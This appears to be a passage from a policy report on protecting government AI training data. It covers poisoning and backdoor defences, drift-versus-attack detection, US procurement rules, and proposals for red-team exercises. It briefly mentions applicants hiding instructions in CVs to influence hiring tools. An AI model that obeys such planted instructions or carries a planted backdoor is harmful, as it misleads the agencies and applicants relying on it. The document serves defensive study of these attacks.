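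NSA and its partners also suggest adding clean data so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples. This advice looks weaker now than it did in May 2025, because extra clean data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests. It may help more against attacks like Phantom Transfer, which depend on the share of the data that is poisoned.

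### Drift, or an attack that looks like drift

Once the forgery checker is in use, the payslips it receives will change. If a payroll firm redesigns its forms, for example, the checker may start to reject genuine payslips. This change in the inputs is called data drift, and the usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer examples.

According to NSA and its partners, slow changes suggest drift and abrupt ones suggest an attack. This rule is a reasonable place to start, but it will often be wrong. A payroll firm can cause an abrupt change by redesigning its forms overnight, and a fraud ring can cause a slow one by submitting a few more forgeries each week.

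Small changes are also hard to notice. Suppose the checker examines 10,000 payslips a week and normally flags 2% of them, or 200. The standard deviation, which measures the ordinary variation from week to week, is:

√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If a poisoned update makes the checker miss 20 forgeries a week that it would have caught before, it flags 180 instead of 200. A fall at least that large would happen by chance in about one week in 13. Over ten weeks the total would be 200 lower than expected, compared with a standard deviation of about 44, so the agency would have good reason to investigate. It might still attribute the change to drift.

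Retraining to correct drift gives an attacker another opportunity, because the new examples come from recent claims. NSA and its partners therefore say that new data and user feedback need the same protection as the original training data. Retraining without checking the new examples could fix the problem with the redesigned forms but also add a backdoor.

### Retiring the data

When the agency no longer needs the payslips, it should securely erase the drives by overwriting them or destroying the encryption key, so that nobody can recover the files from a discarded drive. Erasing a drive doesn't remove copies in backups or on a contractor's servers, or anything the trained model memorised. The provenance ledger also helps the agency trace these if it records where the copies went and which models used them.

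### What is binding

None of this advice is compulsory. Other American documents have more legal force:

| Document | Force |
|---|---|
| May 2025 guidance on AI data security | Advice |
| OMB memo M-25-21, April 2025 | Binding on executive agencies, though defence and intelligence bodies are exempt from parts of it |
| General Services Administration clause on language models, October 2026 | Binding on a supplier once the clause is in its contract |
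| Pentagon contract guidance, October 2026 | Mandatory for the language-model purchases it covers |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Reference work |
| NIST's AI control overlays | Discussion draft issued in January 2026 |

According to the OECD, M-25-21 requires agencies to appoint a chief AI officer, publish a yearly inventory of AI uses and manage the risks of "high-impact" AI. It also requires them to share custom-built AI models and code with other agencies and, where practicable, to publish the code, with some exceptions. This saves money, but it can help attackers. For example, if the benefits agency published its forgery checker, forgers could test their fakes on their own copy before submitting them.

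Whether an agency must apply the stricter safeguards to an AI tool depends on whether the tool counts as high-impact. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) advised that tools that help evaluate job applicants probably don't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency might therefore not have to apply those safeguards to such a tool, even though an applicant could influence it by hiding instructions in a CV.

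The clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, deals more directly with data. It took effect on 19 October 2026. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that suppliers may not train models on government data unless the contract expressly allows it. They must keep that data separate from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends and report security incidents within 72 hours of discovery. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) also lists encrypted transmission and audit logs among the requirements.

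A supplier also has seven days to report a material change that weakens a model's safeguards, increases its bias or makes it less accurate, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. This should help an agency whose assistant starts behaving differently after an update, but not one whose model has a backdoor that the supplier doesn't know about. The 72-hour limit for reporting incidents doesn't apply until somebody discovers an incident.

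The final clause is narrower than GSA's June draft. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the draft required reports of any incident affecting a contractor that handled government data. The final version covers only incidents that affect the language model and may affect government data. The clause also doesn't apply if the language model is incidental to the product or if a contractor uses it only for internal work. A contractor could use its own chatbot to summarise an agency's files without following this clause, though other data rules might apply.

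Many suppliers build products around another company's model. *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (Legal 500, 2026) notes that these suppliers remain responsible under the clause but may depend on the model's developer to tell them about incidents. Suppliers can check subcontractors partly by collecting the subcontractors' own attestations, which have the same weakness as certificates of clean data.

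GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its normal regulations, so the agency can use it immediately. A formal rule is due to follow, with another round of public comment.

The Pentagon's rules are mainly about political neutrality and factual accuracy. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that contractors must answer a written complaint about a model's output within 15 business days. The rules could still help expose poisoning, because officials may ask how a supplier trained and tested its model, and a complaint about neutrality might be the first sign of a planted bias.

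NIST's taxonomy gives agencies common names for attacks but does not impose separate AI requirements. The May 2025 guidance cites the taxonomy's 2023 edition. NIST's overlays, which adapt its existing catalogue of federal security controls to AI, could have more practical effect. Waters (2025) described this approach in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* when the project began. NIST (2026) circulated an outline for predictive AI, the category that would include a forgery checker, and asked for comments on which controls to add.

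NIST renamed the project in October because a September executive order requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, notes that earlier documents keep their old wording, so an official looking for the rules on a payslip checker may have to search under both names.

Britain also relies on guidance. Its *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, has ten principles, including using AI securely and keeping "meaningful human control at the right stage", the OECD reports. It is less technical than the joint advice that Britain's cyber security centre helped write three months later, but it asks officials to consider whether they need AI at all. This is useful security advice because an agency that decides against AI doesn't create a training set that attackers could poison.

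### Whether agencies follow the rules

Neither the inspector general's warnings to OPM nor GAO's work on taxpayer identity checks measured compliance with the AI rules. Brookings, a think tank, came closer to doing so, finding that most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Even complete information might reveal little about a model's security, because an agency can report that it tested the model even if the test could not have detected a backdoor.

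### What the lack of confirmed attacks shows

None of the thefts, frauds and intrusions described above is a confirmed case of someone poisoning a deployed government model or extracting its training data. The Shanghai and California fraudsters used false images and documents, and the DeepSeek R1 claim is unproven and didn't involve a government system.

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened, because the victims may not notice them. An agency that did find an attack might keep it secret to protect an investigation or avoid helping other attackers. Under the GSA clause, suppliers report incidents to the government, not to the public.

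Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone has poisoned a particular government model. If the agency would detect the attack one time in ten, and would disclose a detected attack one time in five, the chance that the public would hear of an attack is only 2%. After hearing nothing, the chance that someone has poisoned the model is:

(0.3 × 0.98) ÷ (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7) ≈ 29.6%

The lack of reported poisoning offers almost no reassurance. It would be much more reassuring if agencies looked for poisoning with tests that usually detect it and published the results.

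### Proposals for better defences

Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organise attacks on AI developers to find their weaknesses. Intelligence agencies would try to break into the developers' systems, while specialist companies would try to poison models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which an NSA team used publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. The results helped lead to what became US Cyber Command.

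This seems the most valuable of their proposals, because it would provide evidence, rather than guesses, about how easily an attacker could succeed. Banerjee and Aarne would start with one or two volunteer companies and might make the exercises compulsory for large federal contractors by the third year. The attackers would work on copies of the training systems to avoid ruining an expensive model. Banerjee and Aarne admit they don't know how to test poisoning of a model's first training run realistically, because later training might remove the poison.

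They also want NIST to write voluntary security standards for leading developers, with three levels of protection. The lowest level would defend against about ten skilled people with up to $1 million, and the highest against 1,000 people with close to $1 billion and several years. An agency could then ask a supplier which level it meets instead of accepting a general promise. Because the standards would be voluntary, the proposal depends on agencies writing them into contracts.

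A third proposal is a centre, run by the Department of Homeland Security, where developers, data centre operators and security agencies would share information about attacks. The White House has planned a similar centre for critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne would add model developers and protect them from antitrust claims when they share details of poisoning. If one developer found a set of poisoned web pages, the others could search their own data for the same pages, though the public would probably still hear little about such attacks.

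Finally, they want new government research programmes, including work on detecting hidden tampering and securing the computers used for training. This research is well justified because existing filters and tests have performed poorly, but it won't help an agency that has to choose a model this year.

All these proposals focus on the most advanced general-purpose models. They would help protect the model behind the benefits agency's assistant, but not the records the agency uses to fine-tune it, or its smaller forgery checker. The May 2025 advice is more useful for protecting those.

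### Cost, skills and delay

Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of the security measures they recommend would slow developers down. One is to save a copy of the model after every training step, so that investigators can find out when someone tampered with it. For a model with 70 billion weights and 100,000 training steps, the copies alone would take up:

140 gigabytes × 100,000 = 14 million gigabytes

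Saving every thousandth step would cut this to 14,000 gigabytes but make it harder to find the exact step where something went wrong. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest dividing the work on data filters between separate teams, so that no insider knows how all the filters work. They concede that this could produce worse filters and leave too much power with the few people who see the whole system.

Suppliers object to the cost as well. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, asked GSA to introduce its clause in stages and reduce the compliance work. It called some obligations on developers of open-weight models unworkable. PSC's members have an interest in reducing this work because they would pay for it, but expensive rules could also leave agencies with fewer suppliers.

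The skills shortage may be harder to solve. Banerjee and Aarne suggest letting experts run government research programmes for one or two days a week, because many won't leave their main jobs. If a national research agency has to recruit this way, a benefits agency is unlikely to find someone who can inspect a model's weights for backdoors.

Delay also costs money. Suppose the new forgery checker would save the benefits agency $2 million a year, and there is a 5% chance that its training data contains a backdoor that would cost $10 million. The expected loss from the backdoor is $500,000. Even a review that was certain to find it would justify a delay of at most three months, because a longer delay would lose more than that to undetected forgeries. A full year's delay would make sense only if the backdoor were more likely or the damage much greater, as it might be in a system that selects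 military targets.

The agency could hash and sign its 500,000 payslips in far less time than that, using free software and no machine learning specialist. Checking whether the labels are true would take much longer because someone would have to contact the employers.
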